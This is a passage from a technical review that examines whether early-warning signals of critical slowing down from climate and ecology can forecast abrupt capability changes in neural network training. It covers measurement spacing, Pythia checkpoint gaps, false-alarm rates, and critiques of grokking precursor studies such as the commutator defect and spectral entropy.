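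Morr and Boers (2023), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, found that this estimator often gives no valid answer on short records. They proposed fitting a model of the state and its noise either to the autocorrelation at several lags or to the whole frequency spectrum. They tested both versions on 5,000 pairs of simulated series in which the noise changed at random. One series in each pair was approaching a threshold, and the new estimators told the two apart almost perfectly. With only the first 60 per cent of the approach, every method did worse, but these two still did best. Morr and Boers also applied the new estimators to climate-model simulations of the drying of the Sahara about 6,000 years ago, and concluded that the rise in variance came from a real loss of stability.

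These methods need a lot of data. Each of Morr and Boers' windows held 700 measurements and covered 210 to 350 relaxation times at the start of the approach. A window that long would take 70,000 to 115,000 training steps in a direction of weight space that relaxes in 330 steps, and at least two million in a direction that relaxes in 10,000.

Momentum also doesn't fit the kind of memory the estimators assume, because it acts on the restoring force as well as the noise. With μ = 0.9 and ηh = 0.2, the sum in Boettner and Boers' equation is 1.7 and the product is 0.9, so the equation has no real solution.

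### Using the known settings

A climate scientist has to infer the noise from the same record as the stability. In training, the researcher knows η, μ and B at every step and can use them directly. Without momentum, the curvature is

h = (1 − autocorrelation) / η

which gives 2 both before and after the learning-rate cut in the first table, and 0.2 when the minimum becomes flatter. This estimate does not depend on s², as long as the noise is independent from step to step, a condition that Morr and colleagues also state for tipping systems in general. With momentum, the numerator needs an extra factor of 1 + μ. With Adam, η has to be replaced by the effective step size, which the researcher can calculate from the stored values of v.

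Morr and colleagues developed a more general method, for systems with several dimensions, that estimates the restoring force and the noise separately. The average movement from each position gives the force, and the squared size of the movements gives the noise. In their simulated fold with shrinking noise, the method showed that stability was falling and that the shrinking noise caused the variance to fall.

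A researcher can also measure minibatch noise directly, by holding the weights fixed and computing the gradient on many minibatches. This would make it possible to use a method that Morr and Boers rejected for natural systems, which divides the observed spectrum by the noise spectrum and so requires knowing the noise spectrum in advance.

The significance test should also account for the schedule. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that a statistically significant trend can have causes other than critical slowing down, and that testing for it requires artificial records from a suitable null model. For training, one could simulate the one-weight model with the real schedule, the measured noise and a constant curvature. A trend counts as evidence of critical slowing down only if it is clearly stronger than the simulated trends.

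The simplest precaution is to use only stretches of training with constant optimizer settings. Some schedules keep the learning rate constant for most of the run, and in many grokking experiments it never changes. If a run has no such stretch, a researcher can create one by continuing from a checkpoint at fixed settings. Constant settings do not guarantee constant noise, since s² still depends on the weights and Adam's v still changes with the gradients. The stretch may also be too short for slow directions. If the learning rate is constant for 80,000 steps, a direction that relaxes in 10,000 steps goes through only eight relaxation times, too few to estimate one autocorrelation well, let alone a trend.

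## What is measured, and how often

An ecologist can measure the phosphorus in a lake directly, but a neural network has no such obvious state variable. It may have billions of weights, and anything else a researcher records, such as a loss or a test score, is a function of them. A measurement is useful for early warning only if it settles while conditions stay the same and responds to displacements in the direction that is losing stability.

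| Candidate | Does it settle? | Does it register the weakening direction? |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | No, nearly flat directions keep drifting | Yes, among a great many unrelated movements |
| One projection of the weights | Yes, if that direction relaxes quickly | Only if the two directions are close |
| Training loss | Roughly, on a long plateau | Hardly at all |
| Losses on chosen examples | Often, on a plateau | Yes, if the examples need the ability that is about to change |
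| Internal representations | Some measures do, others keep changing | Yes, if the measure covers the affected component |
| Benchmark scores | Yes, near chance level or the maximum | Poorly, because scoring hides small changes |

### Weights and their projections

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats the complete set of weights as the state of training. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, judged it infeasible to fit their statistical model of training to the weights themselves, so they used 14 summary numbers, including the weight norm and the mean and variance of the weights.

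A summary measure can stay nearly constant while a network changes in an important way. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained small networks to tell whether two numbers have the same parity. The networks grokked after a plateau of thousands of epochs. For most of the plateau, the weight norm stayed within about 4 per cent of its value at the start, while the networks' response to temporary changes in weight decay became much more regular.

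Researchers could also project the weights onto the direction in which they move most. But in Xu's grokking runs the curvature grew almost entirely outside the main directions of movement, so this projection could miss a loss of stability elsewhere. A better projection can be found after the jump, because near a fold the state leaves along the direction in which stability is weakening. A researcher could take the difference between the weights just before the jump and just after it began, rerun the training from an earlier checkpoint, and record the projection onto that difference at every step. The rerun would have to use the same minibatches, because a different run may store the same ability in different weights.

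### Average losses and single losses

The training loss is the easiest quantity to record, but it barely changes when a minimum flattens. Near a minimum, a displacement x in a direction of curvature h raises the loss by ½hx², or by ½hV on average, where V is the variance of x. In the one-weight model of the previous section, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient noise variance of 1, reducing h from 2 to 0.2 makes the direction much less stable and increases V 9.1-fold, but ½hV falls by only 9 per cent, from 0.028 to 0.025.

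The loss on a single example is more sensitive than the average loss. The minimum of the average loss is usually not a minimum for each example, so a displacement x changes one example's loss by about gx, where g is the slope of that loss. The variance of this change is g²V, where V is the variance of x, so it also grows 9.1-fold. Once a network fits its training examples perfectly, the slopes of their losses vanish, so on a grokking plateau the examples should come from outside the training set.

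*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that when induction heads formed in language models, the average loss showed only a small bump, where it fell faster for a short time. But the trends in the losses on individual tokens (words or parts of words) changed abruptly.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured how such losses fluctuate together. From each checkpoint they ran short random walks through weight space that stayed near the checkpoint and favoured low loss on ordinary text. During these walks they recorded losses on sequences whose second half repeats the first. The correlation between the losses on repeated tokens in different sequences rose sharply as induction heads formed, while the correlation for non-repeated tokens stayed low. The induction heads' scores began to rise slightly earlier, so the correlation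 marked the transition but gave no advance warning of it.

Their theory suggests why the signal comes so late. In it, a probability distribution over the weights shifts from an old region to a new one. If the new region holds a share π of the probability, the difference between the regions adds a term proportional to π(1 − π) to the covariance of two losses. At π = 0.01, this term is about 4 per cent of its maximum, which it reaches at π = 0.5.

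### Representations and scores

Measures of a network's internal representations can keep changing throughout training. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) cites findings that the representations' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions they use, drops sharply early in pretraining, recovers, and falls again later. A researcher would have to separate fluctuations from this slow change before estimating any recovery rate.

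The score of a single attention head has a different problem, because it is a share between 0 and 1. Suppose the share *a* depends on an underlying quantity *q* through a logistic curve, so that a small change in *q* changes *a* by *a*(1 − *a*) times as much. Even if the fluctuations in *q* stay the same size, the variance of *a* grows about 160-fold as *a* rises from 0.02 to 0.5. The scale causes this growth, which can be mistaken for a loss of stability. Recording the log-odds, ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)], removes the effect.

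Pass-or-fail scores can also make steady improvement look like a long plateau followed by a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the network gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score goes from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from no progress on a test of 100 questions. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the score goes from 11 to 90 per cent.

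A score can also hide fluctuations completely. If a network always gives its most probable answer, the probability of the right answer can rise from 1 to 30 per cent without changing the score, as long as some wrong answer remains more probable.

Researchers disagree about how many of the sudden gains in larger models come from such scoring rules, but abrupt changes also occur in continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) used continuous statistics and found a reorganisation around epochs 230 to 250 in a model with 3.6 million weights. It leaves testing for critical slowing down to future work.

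Benchmark scores also depend on the learning-rate schedule. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with models whose entire training run was 20 or 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints scored lower, although they had been trained on as much text. Part of a rise in scores late in a run may therefore come from the falling learning rate.

### How a stable direction masks a weakening one

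Most of these measurements mix the weakening direction with others that remain stable. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated the effect of this mixing near a fold. Let X be the displacement in the weakening direction, and Y an independent fluctuation at right angles to it, with constant variance. A measurement Z at an angle θ to X equals X cos θ + Y sin θ, so

Var(Z) = cos²θ Var(X) + sin²θ Var(Y)

For θ = 80°, cos²θ is 0.03 and sin²θ is 0.97. The table assumes that X and Y have the same variance and relaxation time at a distance of 1 from the fold, and that the noise strength σ is 1.

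| Distance to the fold | Variance of X | Variance of Z | Autocorrelation of X at lag 0.5 | Autocorrelation of Z at lag 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 0.04 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 2.50 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

While the variance of X rises tenfold, that of Z rises by only 27 per cent. If an alarm requires a rise of 50 per cent, it goes off at a distance of 0.44 for X and 0.003 for Z. Even a driver as slow as r = 0.001 is moving as fast as the system relaxes at a distance of 0.006, so the alarm for Z would go off only after the formulas had stopped applying.

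Mistaking Z for X would also make the remaining distance look much larger than it is. Because variance grows as the inverse square root of the distance, a 27 per cent rise would suggest that 62 per cent of the original distance remained, when the true figure was 1 per cent.

An angle of 80° is close alignment for a neural network. Xu's transformers had 290,000 weights, and cos²θ averages 1/290,000 for a random direction in a space with that many dimensions. With a direction that random, even a thousandfold rise in Var(X) would raise Var(Z) by only about a third of one per cent.

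At exactly 90° there is no warning, a case that Dylewsky, Anand and Bauch (2024) call a "silent catastrophe" in *Early Warning Signals for Bifurcations Embedded in High Dimensions*. They recommend measuring in many places. In one test, they simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder, which starts to shed vortices when the flow is fast enough, and searched for warning signs at each point separately. The signs appeared across much of the wake, but not in the horizontal flow directly behind the cylinder. If the approximate size of the affected region is known, they suggest looking for a coherent rise in these signs across a region of that size.

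The equivalent for a network would be to follow every attention head, or the losses on many groups of related examples, and look for a rise that related measurements share. A rise in a single series would be weak evidence, because testing 500 series at the 5 per cent level would give about 25 false alarms.

### The spacing of measurements

The autocorrelation between measurements Δ steps apart is exp(−Δ/τ), where τ is the relaxation time. For checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and a relaxation time of 50 steps, the autocorrelation is exp(−20), which is practically zero. It reaches 0.1 only when τ has grown to about 434 steps.

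Even an autocorrelation of 0.1 would be undetectable in a short record, because an estimate from 20 points has a standard error of about 0.22. The autocorrelation has to reach about 0.45 to exceed two standard errors, which requires a relaxation time of 1,250 steps, 25 times the starting value. In a fold, the relaxation time reaches that length when about 1/600 of the original distance to the fold remains.

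Variance can be estimated from sparse samples, because the spread of the values does not depend on how often they are measured. The estimate has a relative standard error of about √(2/(N − 1)), where N is the number of independent measurements. This is 32 per cent for 20 points, and reducing it to 10 per cent requires 201. A doubling of variance between two windows of 20 points each would not be significant in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which requires about a 2.2-fold increase.

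A steady drift of only 0.17 standard deviations per checkpoint also doubles the variance in a window of 20 checkpoints. Subtracting a trend removes the drift, but also some of the slow fluctuations that the researcher wants to measure.

Measuring more often helps until the spacing is shorter than the relaxation time τ. Beyond that, neighbouring values are too similar to add much, and a window of T steps contains at most about T/τ independent values. For τ = 50, a window of 20,000 steps contains about 400, which reduces the error of the variance estimate from 32 to 7 per cent. For τ = 1,000 it contains only about 20, so logging every step would improve the estimate very little.

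Researchers who save checkpoints frequently can test how much the spacing matters by repeating their analysis with fewer of them. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) recorded the weights of small networks every 100 steps, then repeated its analysis with every second, every fifth and every tenth checkpoint. The same check on variance and autocorrelation would show whether a warning depends on dense sampling.

### The Pythia checkpoints

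Many studies of how language models develop use Pythia, a set of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 154 checkpoints of each model. They saved checkpoints at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Every model processes 2,097,152 tokens per step.

| Step | Tokens seen | Steps since the previous checkpoint |
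|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.54 billion | 128 |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 256 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 488 |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 1,000 |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 1,000 |

Induction heads form between the consecutive checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found them absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000 in five Pythia models. Induction heads depend on heads that attend to the previous token. According to *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026), the score for this behaviour jumped from 0.37 to 0.95 over the same interval in two models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also dates induction heads to around step 1,000, in seven models.

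The early checkpoints are closer together but unsuitable for autocorrelation. Because their spacing doubles each time, no interval between two of them occurs more than twice up to step 512. The learning rate is also rising over this period. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) gives Pythia's warmup as 1,430 steps, so induction heads form before it ends. If the rise is linear, the rate almost doubles between steps 512 and 1,000.

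More checkpoints from the same run would not have been enough to show a trend in the variance. If the relaxation time were 50 steps, the first 1,000 steps would contain only about 20 independent values, which would give a single estimate of the variance with an error of 32 per cent.

Some studies use only part of the grid. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) could not determine whether induction heads in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model came before another change in attention, because both appeared between the checkpoints it used at steps 512 and 3,000. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly 20 billion tokens apart. This spacing is useful for finding the order in which skills appear, but it equals about 9,500 Pythia steps.

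The checkpoints of other public models are even less suited to this purpose. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) considered Pythia the only family with early enough checkpoints, since the first OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that the newer Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, and that SmolLM3's checkpoints are 40,000 steps (about 94 billion tokens) apart.

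### Denser logs and more runs

Researchers can avoid these gaps by training a model themselves. Lee and colleagues found the public checkpoints too coarse around the formation of induction heads, so they trained a Pythia model with 14 million weights from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps.

Frequent saves of a large model take a lot of storage. At four bytes per weight, one copy of the 12-billion-weight model takes 48 gigabytes, and saving it every ten steps throughout training would take almost 700 terabytes. Recording 10,000 chosen numbers at every step would take less than 6 gigabytes. They need not take much computation either. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training step on the same text, so testing 100 extra sequences every ten steps would add about 0.3 per cent to the computation in a Pythia run. But the researcher has to choose the measurements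 before knowing which ability will change.

Replicate runs let researchers estimate the variance at a single step instead of over a window. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds for each of five model sizes, up to 410 million weights, with the same 154 checkpoints per run. Ten runs give a variance estimate with an error of 47 per cent. The error falls to 26 per cent with the 30 small models in Howe's main set, and reducing it to 10 per cent would require 201 complete runs.

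Different seeds may also reach the same stage at different times. Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks on modular addition and grouped them by their route through training. The average time to converge ranged from about 1,800 epochs in the fastest group to 5,450 in the slowest. Between those epochs, some networks had generalised and others had not, which again raises the variance between seeds without any loss of stability.

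Branches from one checkpoint avoid this at first, because they start from the same weights and differ only in their minibatches. Ignashin and colleagues used 50 such branches to study noise near a minimum. For a relaxation time of 50 steps, 201 branches of 250 steps each would give the variance to within about 10 per cent. Measuring it at one point in training would therefore take around 50,000 steps, a third of a Pythia run.

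### Restarting and disturbing a run

It is cheaper to measure recovery directly, by disturbing one of two copies of a checkpoint and training both on the same minibatches. In the one-weight model, the noise affects both copies equally and cancels out of the distance d between them:

d(t+1) = (1 − ηh)d(t)

If the distance halves in 35 steps, the relaxation time is 35/ln 2, or about 50 steps. Training ten shifted copies and one unshifted copy for 150 steps from each of ten checkpoints would take 16,500 steps, about 12 per cent of a Pythia run. Each checkpoint has to include the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data, because otherwise restarting would itself disturb the run.

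No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have perturbed a network's weights at successive checkpoints before an abrupt change and timed the recovery. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same procedure, but to test whether the copies reached similar solutions. Shifting a single weight at the start of training was enough to send two image classifiers to separate regions of low loss. Shifts of the same size had much less effect after only 0.5 per cent of training.

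The distance between the copies grew as training continued, though not exponentially. This is evidence against treating all the weights together as a settled state, although the copies may have moved back together in some directions while spreading apart in others. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) found exponential growth over about 30 epochs and measured its rate at different learning rates. These measurements started from the networks' initial weights, so they do not show how recovery changes as a transition approaches.

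Lin and Wang came closer to a transition. They saved complete training states along the plateaus of 70 grokking runs and restarted from 23,926 of them. They trained ten branches from each state, changing the weight decay by a different amount in each branch for 500 epochs before restoring it, and recorded how much earlier or later each branch generalised.

In one parity run, temporary changes to weight decay before about epoch 5,000 affected when the network generalised, but in no consistent order. From around epoch 5,500, an increase brought generalisation forward and a decrease delayed it, and larger changes had larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance level at that point, and the undisturbed network did not reach 95 per cent until epoch 9,625.

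If the network had settled in every direction, a disturbance that ended thousands of epochs before the jump would not have changed the jump's timing. The timing did shift, so the effect must have persisted in at least one direction, as expected from slow movement along a manifold. Other directions seem to have become more stable. The later the disturbance, the more often a straight path of low test loss connected the disturbed network's solution to the undisturbed one.

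These results come from 30 of the 1,000 parity networks, which Lin and Wang selected from the 105 that had a long enough plateau and a clean enough jump. They also trained on all the data at every step, so there was no minibatch noise from which to calculate early-warning statistics.

Experiments with stronger disturbances test whether a system escapes from a state, rather than how fast it recovers within it. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) distinguishes the two and argues that the meaning of a warning depends on the kind of disturbance. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), one large disturbance to the weights prevented a network from grokking a command-translation task within the available time, while a similar disturbance made networks grok a bracket-matching task sooner. Neither result gives a recovery rate.

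Two other experiments tracked recovery, but after large shocks to the learning process. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) amplified an image classifier's gradients for several steps. The classifier's loss then recovered slowly, at very different speeds across 20 seeds. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) restarted an agent from 23 checkpoints, randomly reversed part of its learning signal, and observed its performance afterwards. It chose checkpoints that performed well, so they were not a series approaching a known threshold.

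*Feature Lottery?* (2026) includes, but does not analyse, recovery curves for networks that had temporarily trained under harmful settings. Networks that had deteriorated gradually recovered, while those that had collapsed did not recover within eight epochs.

*First-Passage Approach to Optimizing Perturbations for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) did time recovery from disturbances, with the aim of speeding up training. The experiments either reset the 30 per cent of weights with the smallest values or shrank all the weights and added noise, then timed how long the network took to reach a target accuracy. For each method, the time was about the same over a wide range of starting points, but disturbances this large do not test for critical slowing down.

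## Warning signals tried on training runs

Researchers lack direct measurements of how networks recover during training, so they have looked for other changes that come before an abrupt one. Four studies from 2026 report such precursors, sometimes tens of thousands of training steps ahead. Their practical value depends on how often they also appear in runs without an abrupt change, and their relevance to tipping theory depends on whether they reflect critical slowing down.

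In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) call any pattern that precedes an abrupt shift an "early warning signal" and treat critical slowing down as one example. A study of training measures critical slowing down only if it estimates how quickly the system recovers from a disturbance, or the size and persistence of fluctuations around a settled state.

### Lead time and false alarms

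The lead time is the number of steps between an alarm and the event. A long lead time alone is weak evidence that an alarm works, because an alarm that goes off at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time and never misses an event. We also need the false-alarm rate, the share of runs without the event in which the alarm still goes off. Lowering an alarm's threshold usually lengthens the lead time and adds false alarms. Boettiger and colleagues recommend plotting the share of events detected against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for a signal no better than chance.

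A researcher who studies only runs that changed cannot calculate a false-alarm rate. Suppose 20 of an experiment's 100 runs grok, and an alarm goes off in all 20 of them and in 40 of the other 80. The alarm detects every run that groks, but a run in which it goes off has only a one in three chance of grokking. Confusing these two figures is the prosecutor's fallacy, named after the argument that a suspect must be guilty because few innocent people would match the evidence.

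Selecting runs in this way can even create a signal. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population under constant conditions. The population had a stable size but died out if chance took it below a threshold, which happened in 266 of 1,000 runs. They found stronger upward trends in variance and autocorrelation just before these collapses than in unselected runs, although no run was approaching a bifurcation.

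The reason is that a population can die out by chance only if a series of unlucky steps takes it quickly away from its usual size. Such a series raises both statistics, and choosing the collapsed runs ensures that each record ends with one. Boettiger and Hastings instead fitted a model of an approaching fold to the same records, and the fits showed no approach in any of the 266. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any unusually large excursion can mislead in this way, even if the system then returns to its old state.

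The same problem affects a well-known case in ecology. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that variance and autocorrelation appeared to rise before Atlantic cod collapsed in the early 1990s, but that researchers had chosen the cod record because it ended in a collapse. Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments that keep every replicate, whatever its outcome. Researchers who train networks can do this easily, and can also count false alarms in capability-blocked control runs, where they change the data or the network so that the ability cannot form.

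### Swapping two gradient steps

As Xu found, the result of gradient steps on two minibatches, A and B, depends more and more on their order before a network groks arithmetic. The commutator defect, D, is the distance between the end points of the two orders, divided by the lengths of both steps:

D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|ηg_A| · |ηg_B|)

Here θ_AB stands for the weights after A and then B, g_A and g_B for the gradients on the two minibatches, and η for the learning rate. If the weights can move in only one direction, and the steps are small, this becomes

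D ≈ |h_B/g_B − h_A/g_A|

where h_A and h_B are the curvatures of the loss on the two minibatches. The defect thus rises when curvature grows, but also when gradients shrink. If every gradient fell tenfold and the curvature stayed the same, D would rise tenfold. Gradients usually do shrink as a network fits its training data, although the curvature may shrink with them.

The formula also shows that D is not a recovery rate. Under plain gradient descent, a disturbance decays at the rate ηh, where h is the average curvature, but D is zero whenever the two minibatches have the same curvature and the same gradient, whatever h is.

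In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu tested the defect on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in Dyck, it counts the open brackets at each point in a string. The alarm goes off when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of the run. Of 13 SCAN runs, 12 grokked, and the alarm came before grokking in 11 of them and never came in the twelfth. Of 16 Dyck runs, 15 grokked, and the alarm came first in all 15. It came between 200 and 112,000 steps before grokking.

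Xu fitted a power law to the 11 SCAN runs, with an R² of 0.990:

lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

The table compares the formula with four of these runs.

| Learning rate | Alarm step | Grokking step | Measured lead | Lead from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 | 1,030 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 2,650 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 | 14,500 | 13,600 |
| 0.00001 | 3,000 | 115,000 | 112,000 | 139,600 |

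In the last row, the formula puts the alarm 24,600 steps before training began. The lead can't exceed the number of training steps before grokking, so a power law with an exponent above 1 must fail for runs that grok late enough. The SCAN formula fails when grokking takes more than about 39,000 steps. The Dyck formula also fails, giving a lead of 70,600 steps for a run that grokked at step 68,000.

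The close fit mostly results from how Xu defines the lead, as the grokking step minus the alarm step. The alarm came between steps 700 and 3,000 in all 11 runs, while grokking came between steps 1,700 and 115,000. Because the alarm step varies so much less than the grokking step, the lead would track the grokking step almost regardless of what set off the alarm. An alarm fixed at step 600 would have come before grokking in all 12 runs that grokked, and would have given a longer lead than the defect did in each of the 11.

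The formula cannot be used to forecast either, because it needs the grokking step as its input. Two of the runs in the table had the same learning rate and an alarm at the same step, but one took four times as long as the other to grok.

The measured leads also depend on how grokking is defined. Xu requires 98 per cent test accuracy in three successive tests. At the highest learning rate on Dyck, accuracy crossed that level more than 80 times in each run. In one of these runs, the alarm came at step 900, 11,000 steps before grokking by Xu's definition. But accuracy also first reached 98 per cent at step 900, so the lead would be zero if grokking were defined as the first crossing.

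### Alarms in runs that never grokked

For the two arithmetic operations that never led to grokking, the defect still rose to between 30 and 50 times its early value, well past the tenfold criterion. That criterion would trigger a warning for all six operations in the study, but only four led to grokking, so the warning would not help a researcher predict whether grokking was coming. Xu therefore calls the rise necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

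The total growth was at least 513-fold for operations that grokked and at most 47-fold for the others, so a threshold between these values would have removed the false alarms. It would also have shortened the warning time, and Xu notes that the two groups overlap early in training and separate clearly only in hindsight.

For SCAN and Dyck, Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, meaning that none of these runs grokked. This figure does not count false alarms, which are alarms in runs that do not grok.

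Another of Xu's measures has a better control. It tracks the gap in strength between the second and third strongest directions among the last ten changes to the weights. In the arithmetic experiments, this gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs, but it shrank in only 1 of 12 control runs on the same operations. However, the controls had no weight decay, and weight decay itself alters the changes to the weights, so it may partly explain the difference.

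The commutator defect is a precursor of grokking and fits the slow-manifold account of it, but it does not measure critical slowing down. Confining the gradient to the learned directions prevented grokking in arithmetic but only delayed it on SCAN and Dyck.

### An entropy that falls faster and faster

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tracked how evenly a network spreads its internal activity over the available directions. They ran 512 fixed training examples through the network and recorded the activity just before the output. From this they calculated the share p of the variance in each of d independent directions. The spectral entropy is

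H = −Σ p ln p / ln d

H equals 1 when all directions have the same share and 0 when one direction has everything. In ten small transformers that learned addition modulo 97, H started at about 0.78 and had fallen to 0.609 on average when the networks grokked, around step 14,360.

Truong and colleagues' alarm goes off when H drops by more than 0.05 over five successive measurements. It went off before grokking in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average. On a second task, combining rearrangements of five objects, it went off before grokking in only five of ten runs. They attribute the misses to how quickly these networks grokked, which left little time for the detection window.

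They also fitted a formula for the time left until grokking:

remaining steps = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

Differentiating it gives the speed at which the entropy approaches the threshold.

| Gap to the threshold | Remaining steps | Fall in H per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 13,200 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 5,500 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 1,750 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 120 | 0.049 |

The gap closes about 4.5 times as fast at 0.01 as at 0.10. If the entropy slowed as it neared the threshold, the exponent would be below 1, or the entropy would never reach it.

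Truong and colleagues consider the exponent consistent with critical slowing down, but the average speed of approach is a poor measure of how quickly disturbances decay. A fold with a steadily moving driver does produce such an acceleration, with an exponent of 2. Its equilibrium lies √|λ| from the fold point, so the remaining time is proportional to the square of the gap.

But the product of the weights in the two-weight network also accelerates on the way to its halfway point, even though no equilibrium loses stability there. An exponent of 1.65 therefore doesn't distinguish a fold from an escape from a saddle. The variance and autocorrelation of H around its downward trend would be more relevant evidence.

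The formula's forecasts are less precise than they appear from its headline figures. Its R² is 0.54, based on about 1,400 measurements from only ten runs, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of about 3,000 steps. At a gap of 0.05, the forecast is 1,750 steps, plus or minus about 6,000.

Truong and colleagues also report an average error of 4.1 per cent, but only for forecasts made one step before grokking. They put the average advance warning at 12,370 steps, counted from when the forecast first came within 20 per cent of the true value, which can only be identified afterwards. At the initial entropy, the formula gives about 13,000 steps for any run. This is close to the average grokking time, so an early forecast could be roughly right without containing any information about the particular run. Truong and colleagues compared the entropy gap with six other predictors, such as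 the weight norm, but not with the number of steps already taken.

One control run shows that the entropy can fall without grokking. A multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, learned its training sums and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

The transformers solve modular addition with wave-like patterns, and the better their activity matched these patterns, the lower the entropy was (a correlation of −0.82 before grokking). In the perceptron, the match stayed close to zero. The entropy therefore seems to track progress in building a solution, in networks that can build one.

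An intervention supports a link between the fall in entropy and the timing of grokking. The researchers mixed 10 per cent of another example's activity into each example during training, which slowed the fall in entropy and delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. They acknowledge that the mixing could have delayed grokking in other ways too.

### Five measures on 120 events

Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, compared several candidate signals on the same runs. Billa trained transformers of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million weights, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 24 abilities per model and 120 cases in all. An ability counted as present once accuracy had stayed above 10 per cent for five checkpoints. Billa estimates that the 120 cases are equivalent to only about 40 independent ones, because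 levels of the same task and models of similar size behave alike.

To decide whether a measure or the accuracy changed first, Billa calculated the change in each between checkpoints and looked for the time shift that gave the strongest correlation between the two series. A measure counted as a precursor if it had to be shifted later to match the accuracy and the correlation exceeded 0.3.

The effective rank of the representation, which is closely related to the spectral entropy, was the best of the five measures. On the four hard tasks, it was a precursor in all cases in the two smallest models and in 75 per cent of cases in the next two. Across all eight tasks, its median lead in the smallest model was about 700 steps, and its precursor rate fell from 86 per cent in that model to 25 per cent in the model with 25 million weights. The 25 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 75 per cent for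 hard tasks, which make up half of the total and would alone give 37.5 per cent.

The easy tasks lower the overall rate because the networks learn them within the first 1,000 steps, while the rank of all representations collapses and partly recovers. During that period, a signal from any one task is hard to separate from these broader changes.

The local learning coefficient, which estimates the complexity of the loss surface around the current weights, gave no early warning in any of 24 cases. It changed at the same time as accuracy in 23 and later in one. Billa contrasts this with earlier work on networks that learned a single task, where the coefficient did mark stages of development. Two gradient-based measures gave weak or inconsistent signals.

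The largest curvatures of the loss were precursors in 17 per cent of cases. Of the five measures, curvature is the closest to the quantities in tipping theory, but the largest values are the wrong ones for detecting a fold, where the smallest curvature falls to zero. The largest curvature matters for the 2/η limit. None of the five measures is a recovery rate, so the study does not test for critical slowing down.

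It cannot measure false alarms either, because every ability emerged in every model. The comparison of shifted series uses the whole run, including the part after the event. It can show that a change came first, but it provides no rule for raising an alarm during training.

Billa tested whether the rank early in training predicts the order in which a model learns its tasks. The rank correctly ordered 88 per cent of pairs with one easy and one hard task, but the task descriptions alone could have done the same. It correctly ordered 78 per cent of pairs within the hard group and 27 per cent within the easy group, while guessing would get 50 per cent right in either group. Some pairs of tasks switched order between model sizes, and the rank predicted the direction of the switch only 26 per cent of the time.

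The signal was inconsistent in public language models. Billa measured the rank in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights, using seven sets of test questions that covered grammar, arithmetic, factual recall and other skills. The rank changed after performance did in the smaller model, and the results were mixed in the larger one. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights showed no distinct signal around a known jump in arithmetic performance near step 65,000.

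Billa suggests that a precursor appears only when the test examples resemble the training data, as they did in the artificial tasks. The Pythia sets also had only 16 to 200 examples each, so noise could have hidden a weak signal.

### Runs in which the ability cannot form

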